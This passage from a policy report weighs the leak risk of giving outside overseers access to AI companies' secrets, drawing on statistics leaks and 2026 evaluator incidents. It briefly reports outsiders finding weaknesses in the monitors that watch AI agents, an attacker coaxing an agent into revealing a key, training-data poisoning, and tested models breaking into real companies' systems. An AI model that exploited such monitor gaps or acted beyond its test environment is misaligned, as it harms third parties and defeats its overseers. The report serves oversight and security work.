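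One rival explanation, that leakers feared being caught, is harder to dismiss. In March 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* published an earlier analysis by Kurov of 207 British releases. According to PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics*, 172 of them surprised the market, and in 59.7% of those cases prices had moved in the right direction beforehand. Chance alone would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time. Reuters found that the pound moved in the right direction before retail sales releases in eight months out of 12, which is weaker evidence, since chance would produce eight or more about one time in five. Anyone who was leaking could read these stories and see that researchers were watching. Fear of being caught may therefore explain part of the fall, and a before-and-after study can't separate its effect from that of losing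 access.

On 18 July 2017, when the first inflation figures under the new rule were released, the pound fell by more than half a cent in the minutes before publication and by almost as much again afterwards, Business Recorder reported. Some traders suspected another leak. Others thought the pound was due for a fall after reaching a ten-month high, and later data favour that explanation.

### American releases under embargo

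*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) studied stock and government bond futures around 30 U.S. economic releases from January 2008 to March 2014. Twenty of the releases moved markets, and for nine of those, prices began moving before the data came out. This early movement made up about 40% of the price adjustment. The paper estimated the profits from trading on it at $95 million in stock futures and $89 million in bond futures over six years.

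The researchers couldn't find out how many people saw each figure early, so they phoned and emailed the organisations to ask about their security procedures and compared those instead. Some organisations gave journalists the figures early in a guarded "lock-up" room, while others sent them electronically and asked journalists not to share them.

| How the figure came out | Market-moving releases | Releases with drift |
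|---|---|---|
| Posted online, with no early copy for journalists | 4 | 2 |
| Early copy in a lock-up room | 13 | 5 |
| Early copy sent electronically | 3 | 2 |

These counts alone show very little. Half of the releases with no early copy drifted, so journalists with early access can't explain all of the drift. Drift varied more clearly with the type of publisher, occurring in four of the 13 releases from bodies that follow the federal government's strict release rules and five of the seven from other publishers. When the researchers controlled for publisher type in a regression, early copies were associated with stronger drift, especially electronic copies.

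They also tested the forecasting explanation. Predictions based on the best-ranked analysts beat the consensus for five releases, but only one of those five had shown drift. A private daily index of online prices predicted surprises in the inflation figures, but those had shown no drift either. The researchers left the cause open and thought that leaks and superior forecasting might both contribute.

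In *Can information be locked up?* (2016), Bernile, Hu and Tang looked for informed trading during the embargo on Federal Reserve interest-rate announcements. Of the 126 announcements they studied from September 1997 to June 2013, 25 surprised the market. In the half hour before those 25, when journalists already had the news, orders for stock futures leaned in the profitable direction by 8 to 9% of trading volume more than before unsurprising announcements. There was no such lean in the preceding half hour, before journalists had the news. Skilled forecasting is an unlikely explanation, because forecasters would have had no reason to wait for the embargo. The researchers estimate the profits at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million, a wide range because little can be known about who was trading.

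Twenty-five surprises is a small sample, and the result depends partly on how one defines a surprise. It holds under stricter thresholds, but under a standard alternative definition only four announcements qualify and the effect is no longer significant. Bernile and colleagues also could not tell whether the information came from journalists or from Federal Reserve insiders who timed their leaks to make journalists look like the source.

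Bernile and colleagues found nothing unusual in stock futures before the jobs, inflation or GDP figures, but stock futures trade thinly at 8:30 in the morning. The other American study found drift before two of the three GDP releases, though only in government bonds. Someone who checks a single market can easily miss signs of a leak.

### Leaks through people and leaks through systems

The Federal Reserve has also had to investigate its own leaks. Bernile and colleagues cite press reports from December 2014 that Goldman Sachs and Medley Global Advisors, which sells policy research to investors, had received confidential information before its release. In those cases the information apparently passed from person to person. People also broke the rules of the Labor Department's lock-up. One journalist used a phone that should have been in a box, and a news agency accidentally sent out figures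 too early. The department banned one supposed news outlet after learning that it existed to send data to financial firms.

Other leaks came through technical systems. In 2015 the SEC charged two people with hacking into the newswires that distribute company announcements. Traders who bought the stolen announcements made more than $100 million. In one case they began trading ten minutes after the company sent its results to the newswire. Some currency traders got the audio of Bank of England press conferences early. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, accidentally published its forecast before the finance minister's budget speech, and its chair resigned. An investigation blamed existing IT weaknesses and poor leadership, according to a summary by AllMind.

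A shorter list of officials would not have prevented any of these system failures, which are part of each organisation's fixed risk. The newswires were also a shared source of leaks for the companies that used them.

### How AI secrets differ from statistics

A legal duty of silence did not stop the drift in Britain, and confidentiality rules in AI law may have the same weakness. If the regulator, evaluator and board in the running example leaked as often as the retail sales readers may have, their 16 people would produce a leaker about once every 14 years. That rate is probably too high for a training method. A retail sales figure fits in a text message, anyone with a trading account can use it, and a typical surprise is worth about £220,000 within minutes on a £100 million position. A training method takes one expert to explain and another to use, and a buyer may need months to profit from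 it. News of a failed safety test is more like a retail sales figure, because if the company has listed shares, traders can profit from the news until it is announced.

Statistics also stop being sensitive once the ONS publishes them, so former officials don't add to the leak risk in the way that former evaluators do.

The largest difference between leaked statistics and leaked AI methods is that the statistics move prices. Even so, researchers needed years of monthly releases and a sudden change in the rules to make a convincing case that early access was to blame. An AI company that stopped showing its methods to officials would have no price record like the pound's to check whether this had reduced leaks.

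## Why algorithmic insights leak differently from model weights and documents

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI fit in a text message. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, depends on a mechanism called attention that a researcher can explain in a short conversation. A trained model, by contrast, can take days to copy over an ordinary internet connection. An overseer might see an idea, a document that describes it, or the model built with it. The number of people with access affects leak risk far more for the idea than for the model.

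### What RAND asked 20 experts

To study how insights leak, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts came in person and ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature. They catalogued 44 routes an attacker could use to obtain an insight, and the experts judged whether each was feasible for five grades of attacker, from a hobbyist with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

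Thirty-eight of the routes came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets. Five of these six need only a person or device that sees, hears or remembers something. In 1945, for example, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which went undiscovered until 1952. A device like that could pick up a training method in one meeting but would be useless for stealing a model file.

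The experts worried most about leaks through people, especially employees who let something slip at a conference or party. They thought even a hobbyist could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software.

These judgements are about what an attacker could do, not how often it happens, so they don't give a leak rate. Most of the experts came from security, and only one listed AI research as a field of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy might overhear an insight than whether a rival could use it.

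The study describes each insight by six properties. Four of them affect how hard it is to protect:

- Size is how much information a thief has to take. An insight can be a few lines of pseudocode or a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access is how many people need the insight to do their jobs.
- Medium is where the insight exists, such as in code, slides or someone's memory.
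- Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the company's products.

An algorithmic insight's transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. Transferability is how easily the insight works in other models, and shelf life is how long it keeps giving an advantage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so an AI company can't assume that its most valuable insights are too large or complicated to steal.

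### A file, a document and a sentence

| | Model file | Design document | Idea that fits in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one server hold it? | Yes, or a small group of servers | In principle, but people download and email copies | No, because everyone who understands it has a copy |
| Does taking it leave a trace? | Usually, because the transfer is so large | Often, unless the thief photographs it | Rarely |
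| Can the owner recall it? | Only if nobody has passed on a copy | Sometimes, if the owner can find every copy | No |
| What does a thief need to use it? | Computers powerful enough to run it | Computing power, data and skilled engineers | The same, plus the ability to work out missing details |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers). If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, and copying it at 100 megabits per second takes about two and a half days. A one-megabyte document takes less than a tenth of a second at the same speed.

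Transferring model weights can take long enough for the owner to notice. For documents, access logs and print histories can help investigate a leak afterwards, and some monitoring systems can now cut off access before a theft is complete, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. None of these tools records conversations, through which an algorithmic insight can leak. Even if a court orders a former engineer to return files, the engineer still knows the methods.

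The same secret often exists in several forms, so protecting a document that describes it does not protect the other copies. The cheaper training method in the running example might be in the code, in a design document and in the heads of 20 staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a finished model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

### Why headcount matters most for ideas

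The 16 overseers in three organisations add different amounts of risk depending on what they receive, assuming the earlier invented leak rates of 0.02 a year for each organisation's systems and 0.001 a year for each person.

If the 16 people at the three organisations only send questions to a model on the company's own servers, none of them holds the weights, and doubling their number makes almost no difference to the chance that the weights leak. If the company emails them a design document, the added leak rate is 0.06 for the three organisations and 0.016 for the people, or 0.076 in total. Doubling the number of people raises it to 0.092, an increase of 21%. If the company explains the method aloud and nobody writes it down, the added rate is only 0.016, but it doubles when the number of people doubles.

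In this example, a spoken explanation is much safer than an emailed document, but nearly all of its remaining risk comes from the number of listeners. Quist's square law for careless talk applies mainly to ideas, since two colleagues talking in a bar can give away a method but not a terabyte of weights.

Even a careful count of people can be too low, because software can also pass on an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't authorised to see it.

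### One model or every later model

A stolen model file gives a thief one usable model, which becomes outdated. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model and only ran it could therefore expect to have an equally good model of its own about seven months later.

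A stolen training method remains useful until a better one replaces it. If the method cuts the computing power needed for training to a third, every training run the thief does until then achieves what would otherwise take three times as much computing power.

Some methods are worth much more than that. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much computing power in training to match o1 on graduate-level science questions. The estimate came from a curve relating the computing power used to train OpenAI's earlier models to their test scores. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about ten times, but with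 a range from one to 100. Part of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers, and about a tenth of the tests showed no improvement.

A few insights seem to account for most algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, made up 72% of the measured efficiency gains in language models, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this pattern holds inside companies, most of the leak risk comes from a handful of secrets, and an overseer who learns none of them adds little to it.

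However, a method is worth little to a thief who can't use it. Training a competitive model takes computing power, data and engineers, and some methods help small developers much less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that ten years of better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient, but finds that the gain for very small training runs could be only about 20 times. Even companies that copy others have to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

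Techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts or extra training on a narrow task, can be cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that anyone can download. A thief who can't use a method may still be able to sell it to someone who can.

### How a method stops being secret

A method can also stop being secret without anyone leaking it. As *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains, American law lets anyone discover a trade secret independently or work it out by taking a product apart.

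Several AI companies independently discovered one of the field's most important insights. In 2022 Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" finding about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. At least three companies therefore had the same secret, and none could have kept it exclusive by preventing leaks from its own staff.

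Publishing an insight ends its secrecy for everyone. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning models in January 2025 with a paper about them, and later published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*.

Methods also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs. Buck, who regularly talks to researchers at the leading AI companies, writes that some occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets, but nobody has counted these disclosures.

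A product can also reveal a method, or at least show that one exists. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, so rivals knew the approach was worth copying. A cheaper way of training leaves no such sign. Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. Fast Company Middle East reported that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it worked. Training on another model's answers can pass on much of its ability without revealing how its developer achieved it. Epoch AI thinks this may cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy.

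### How long the advantage lasts

OpenAI was working on reasoning by November 2023, according to Buck and Anders, ten months before o1 came out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, as performing comparably to o1. OpenAI therefore kept its lead for at least ten months before releasing o1, but for only about four months afterward. This is a single case, but it suggests that the release did more to end the lead than anything employees said. In another case, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

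The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models is a broader measure, though its size depends on the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

| Test | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
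| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The gaps in scores between open-weight and closed models don't directly measure the gaps between their developers' methods. Developers of open-weight models usually have less computing power, so their methods may be closer to the best than the scores suggest. But many of them probably train on closed models' answers, which would make their methods look better than they are.

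Buck and Anders tried to estimate how many months into the future an outsider would have to see to learn as much as an employee of a leading AI company knows today. Buck's median guess was 2.5 months, and company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. The guess covers only information that helps make AI safe. Buck thinks new algorithms have been the least important part of that information, so the figure is a weak guide to how long a training method stays valuable to a competitor.

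An insight can be worth years of progress and still stay exclusive for only a few months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of algorithmic progress and finds that AI algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5 times a year, a method that cuts training costs to a third is worth about 14 months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold improvement like the one from reasoning is worth about two and a half years. Yet DeepSeek matched the reasoning model o1 within four months of o1's release.

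### What a short shelf life does to the cost of an overseer

Suppose an overseer with a leak rate of 0.001 a year learns a method on the day the company discovers it, and rivals will find it on their own after T years. The chance that the overseer leaks it before then is about 0.001 × T. A leak is equally likely at any time, so on average it comes halfway through and shortens the company's lead by T/2 years. The expected loss is therefore about 0.001 × T²/2 years of lead, which grows with the square of the time rivals need to find the method.

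| Shelf life | Chance that the overseer leaks in time | Expected loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.03% | 29 minutes |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 4.4 hours |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 4.6 days |

A five-year secret lasts 15 times as long as a four-month one, but the expected loss from sharing it is 225 times as large. If rivals are equally likely to find the method in any month, the expected loss is about twice what it would be if the shelf life were fixed at its average.

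Thieves also need time to use what they steal. If training a new model takes three months, a leak in the last three months of a secret's life does no harm. This delay cuts the expected loss to under two minutes for a four-month secret, but only from 4.6 days to 4.1 for a five-year secret.

An overseer who stays for years will learn more than one secret. If the company finds a new method every four months, and each lasts four months, the expected loss over five years is 15 × 29 minutes, or about seven hours. That is still a fifteenth of the expected loss from sharing one secret that lasts the full five years.

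A company can worry less about sharing a method that its next product will reveal than one that can't be detected in its products. But it has to estimate how long a method will stay secret, and a company that wants to keep overseers out has a reason to overestimate.

### When a few months are worth more

The calculation gives every month of lead the same value, which may be wrong if AI progress speeds up. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a four-month lead gives a company an efficiency advantage of about 1.4-fold. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would give an advantage of more than 20-fold. But if rivals sped up just as much and found the method in 12 days instead of four months, the advantage would again be about 1.4-fold. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether one company speeds up alone.

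A stolen algorithmic insight might help a thief find others. AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, and the company with the best models gains most. Tadepalli modelled whether this could become self-sustaining, with progress continuing to accelerate without more chips or people. That happened in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as a probability. In 80% of the simulations, progress was limited more by how efficiently AI systems did their research than by how many research tasks they could perform. Under those conditions, a method that halved the computing power needed to run a model would let a thief run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could then find further methods.

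The leading company's secrets might also last longer. Buck and Anders expect that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its models, and that gossip might stop. Rivals would then no longer get clues like those o1 gave them.

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that trillions of dollars of American investment would count for nothing if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. Epoch AI's work on copying suggests that this is too strong for algorithmic secrets alone, because copying innovations probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. But that judgement applies to today's pace and doesn't cover a thief who already has plenty of chips.

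The effects of the two changes would multiply. If a method's shelf life rose from four months to a year and progress became ten times faster, the expected loss from one overseer would rise from 29 minutes to 1.8 days of progress at today's pace. For all 16 overseers in the example, it would rise from about eight hours to 29 days.

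## Outside access to AI companies and what has leaked

Unlike the 16 invented overseers in the running example, real overseers now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies and evaluators have published some of the terms of their access.

### Who is inside and what they see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has six people working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October and calls their access "employee-like". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can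 see such material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. No headcount for either seems to be public.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they work against their developers; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

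| Assessor at OpenAI | People and time | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; versions saved during training; some training data; records of changes made to training; monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | No headcount found | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | No headcount found | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
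| Transluce | No headcount found; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests; safety documents |

The Apollo figures come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which assessors may also get source code and technical documentation if their work needs it. Source code can contain a training method, so some assessors could learn algorithmic insights.

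NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each team member, supplies their devices and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

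Working on the company's own devices removes most of the risk that an outside organisation's systems would add. At the rates invented earlier (0.001 leaks a year for each person and 0.02 for each organisation's systems), METR's six staff at Anthropic add 0.006 leaks a year. If Anthropic sent the same material to METR's servers, the figure would be 0.026. The time limits help less than they seem to, because people still know what they learned after they leave. Apollo's six people will spend two person-years inside OpenAI, which gives a 0.2% chance of a leak at the same rate. If they learn something on the first day that stays valuable for a year, the chance is 0.6%.

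Earlier visits were smaller. METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks, in work it published in March 2026, and another to OpenAI for three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research. The visitors looked for holes in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents and found several. For a time, one or two outsiders held a list of weaknesses that could have helped a thief more than many documents would.

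### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

METR says on its website that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it helps the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A serious leak at METR could therefore expose information from several companies at once.

METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even among colleagues who know which model it is, so a stranger who overhears them might learn that "playful-panda" did well on a test but not whose model it is.

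New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR's policy also lists easy mistakes, such as putting a secret in the name of a calendar event that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on a public prediction market about something one knows from work. Another mistake is telling people that METR does not have access to a model, since anyone who hears enough denials can work out which models it does have. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Pooling counts from such logs across several evaluators would give a measured slip rate for overseers, which nobody seems to have.

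These rules govern what staff say, but not where they work or whom they know. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges complains that METR isn't independent enough, but the same facts matter for leaks, since a rival's engineers may be close enough to overhear.

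Hackers have already targeted METR. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. One began in March, when a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server and a software flaw silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got one of the agents to reveal a key that METR used to run a developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its tests routinely produce heavy traffic. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the attacker got none.

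The second incident came closer to leaking secrets. In early May attackers were probing METR's public systems, apparently to get access to advanced models. Around the same time METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of its test results, and a bug made unpublished results readable. The database should have held only data from public models, but someone had put outputs from sensitive models there by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

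As far as METR knows, neither incident involved its most sensitive data, which includes what it knows about companies' architectures and training processes. Both incidents began with a technical mistake, and sharing secrets with fewer METR staff would not have made either less likely. This pattern fits the idea that each organisation adds a fixed risk of its own. METR chose to publish both incidents, so an evaluator that has disclosed none is not necessarily safer.

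### What the law requires of officials

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. This duty seems to cover outside experts who help the European AI Office. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

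Requesting less information limits what a leak can reveal, securing the authority's systems reduces the risk of a leak from them, and deletion reduces the number of old copies. Officials can still remember a method despite these rules. The duty of silence is probably the weakest of these protections, as the British statistics suggest.

California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it exempts the incident reports from public-records requests. The state may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but it must first consider the risk to trade secrets. A report sent to one office may therefore reach several others. Incident reports rarely need to explain a training method, so the secrets most at risk are safety findings. The number of officials in Brussels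 or Sacramento who read such material does not appear to be public.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals.

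*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that it usually removes confidential details.

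Control over reports does little about the fear that the companies gave as their reason, because an evaluator could take a training method to a rival without publishing it. Reuters describes two other ideas that address this fear better: having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

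These measures make oversight harder. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter calling for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and for candid one-on-one conversations with staff. An employee is unlikely to speak openly about a safety problem while a colleague is in the room.

A company's secrets can also be evidence of risk, which makes evaluators' work difficult. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether AI is speeding up a company's own research, which could make dangerous models arrive sooner. The best evidence may be a list of techniques that the company's models discovered, but that list would also be valuable to a rival.

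METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that in November it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have drawn a different conclusion from it.

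METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redaction if it is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as intellectual property and security. A time limit suits algorithmic insights because many lose their value within months. Evidence that would help a rival today could be harmless in a year, though by then it would also be less useful for judging the company's current models.

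The rules on evaluators changing jobs are loose. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman worries mainly that an evaluator hoping for a job will write a flattering report. The gap also matters for secrets, since every official who leaked inspection plans to KPMG had joined the firm or wanted to.

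Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. This is a practical concern. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If one AI company bought an assessor that had worked inside another, it would employ people who knew the other's methods.

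### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private Discord chat were using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts this from Bloomberg's reporting.

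One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access, but the group still had to find the model. It guessed the location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The group apparently did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

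David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He is right that the risk grows with the number of people, but if 2,000 of the customers' staff each had a leak rate of 0.001 a year, the chance that one of them would leak on the first day would be about one in 180. The group got in through a supplier that was not on the list of cleared customers, so cutting that list from 40 companies to 20 would not have stopped the leak.

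Lindner also concluded that China must already have had the model, but that doesn't follow, because the group relied on one member's job and a foreign service would have needed its own way in. The group could use the model but didn't get its weights or the methods behind it, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the account or moving the model.

Mercor's breach shows that seemingly unimportant information can be valuable. How a company names and locates its models may not seem worth keeping secret, but the hackers could use that information once they combined it with the contractor's access. Suppliers' staff may also get less scrutiny than overseers do. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to verify their workers' identities, bars them from using workers in certain countries, and allows OpenAI to run its own ad-hoc checks. By contrast, OpenAI approves each Transluce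 researcher individually before the pilot begins.

### One vendor behind four incidents

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The public first heard of the breaches as separate events. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all four companies had used the same testing vendor, Irregular, and that Irregular confirmed the breaches were part of one issue.

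The tests took place in May. According to OpenAI, a misunderstanding with Irregular left the test systems connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. The models attacked what they found, as instructed. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, and the developers announced them separately over about seven weeks, with Google last.

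This shared failure did not leak the AI companies' secrets, and nobody is known to have obtained a training method, a weights file or a safety finding through it. The victims were the companies whose systems the models entered. It still matters for estimating leak risk because it is a clear case of the common cause that theory predicts. Counting announcements would give four failures at four companies, although all four came from a single failure at one supplier. If Irregular's mistake had exposed its clients' files instead, all four companies could have lost secrets at once, however few people each had cleared.

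### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in October. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

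The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Whether this was a leak depends on what METR was authorised to know, which is unclear from the public accounts. If METR was authorised to have the information, the information reached it by an irregular route. If not, staff leaked it to an overseer, a kind of leak that counting overseers would not predict. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Under the November terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes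 it independently.

### No known leak of a method by an overseer

| Incident in 2026 | Route | Party | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | One person's badly secured server | Overseer | A key for using public models |
| METR, May | Exposed database | Overseer | Nothing, as far as METR knows |
| Mercor breach | Hacked vendor | Supplier | Details of Anthropic's practices |
| Mythos Preview, April | A contractor's access, plus the Mercor details | Supplier | Use of the model |
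| Irregular, May | Shared test system | Supplier | No known AI company secrets |
| OpenAI dismissals | Conversations with METR, by one researcher's account | Staff | Disputed |

None of the 40 cleared customers appears in the table as a source, and no public case seems to show an overseer leaking an algorithmic insight. The lack of such cases is very weak evidence that overseers are safe.

Very few overseers have been in a position to leak a valuable method. By early December 2026 the published headcounts covered six METR staff at Anthropic since mid-October, six from Apollo at OpenAI since about mid-November, and six people on short visits earlier in the year (three who tested monitoring systems and three who investigated the Hugging Face break-in). Even if all of them had learned such a method, the time they had known it, including the months since the short visits ended, would add up to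 less than five person-years. If each overseer had a leak rate of 0.1 a year, a hundred times the rate in the earlier examples, there would still be a 61% chance of no leak in five person-years. Evaluators have tested unreleased models for longer than that, but mostly by asking them questions, which teaches an evaluator little about how the company trained the models.

The public might not know about a leak anyway. A company might suspect nothing for a long time, and if it did suspect a leak, it might prefer to end the contract quietly. If Anthropic took 19 months to notice, as Google did with Ding, it would discover any leak by METR's March 2026 visitor in October 2027.

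## Ways to share that lower the risk each recipient adds

A company can choose how it shares information with overseers even if it doesn't know how often they leak. Different ways of sharing change different parts of the leak calculation: the number of people who know the secret (n), each person's leak rate (λ), the number of organisations that store the secret (m), the leak rate of each organisation's systems (μ), how long the secret stays valuable (t), and the harm one leak does.

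### Fewer copies

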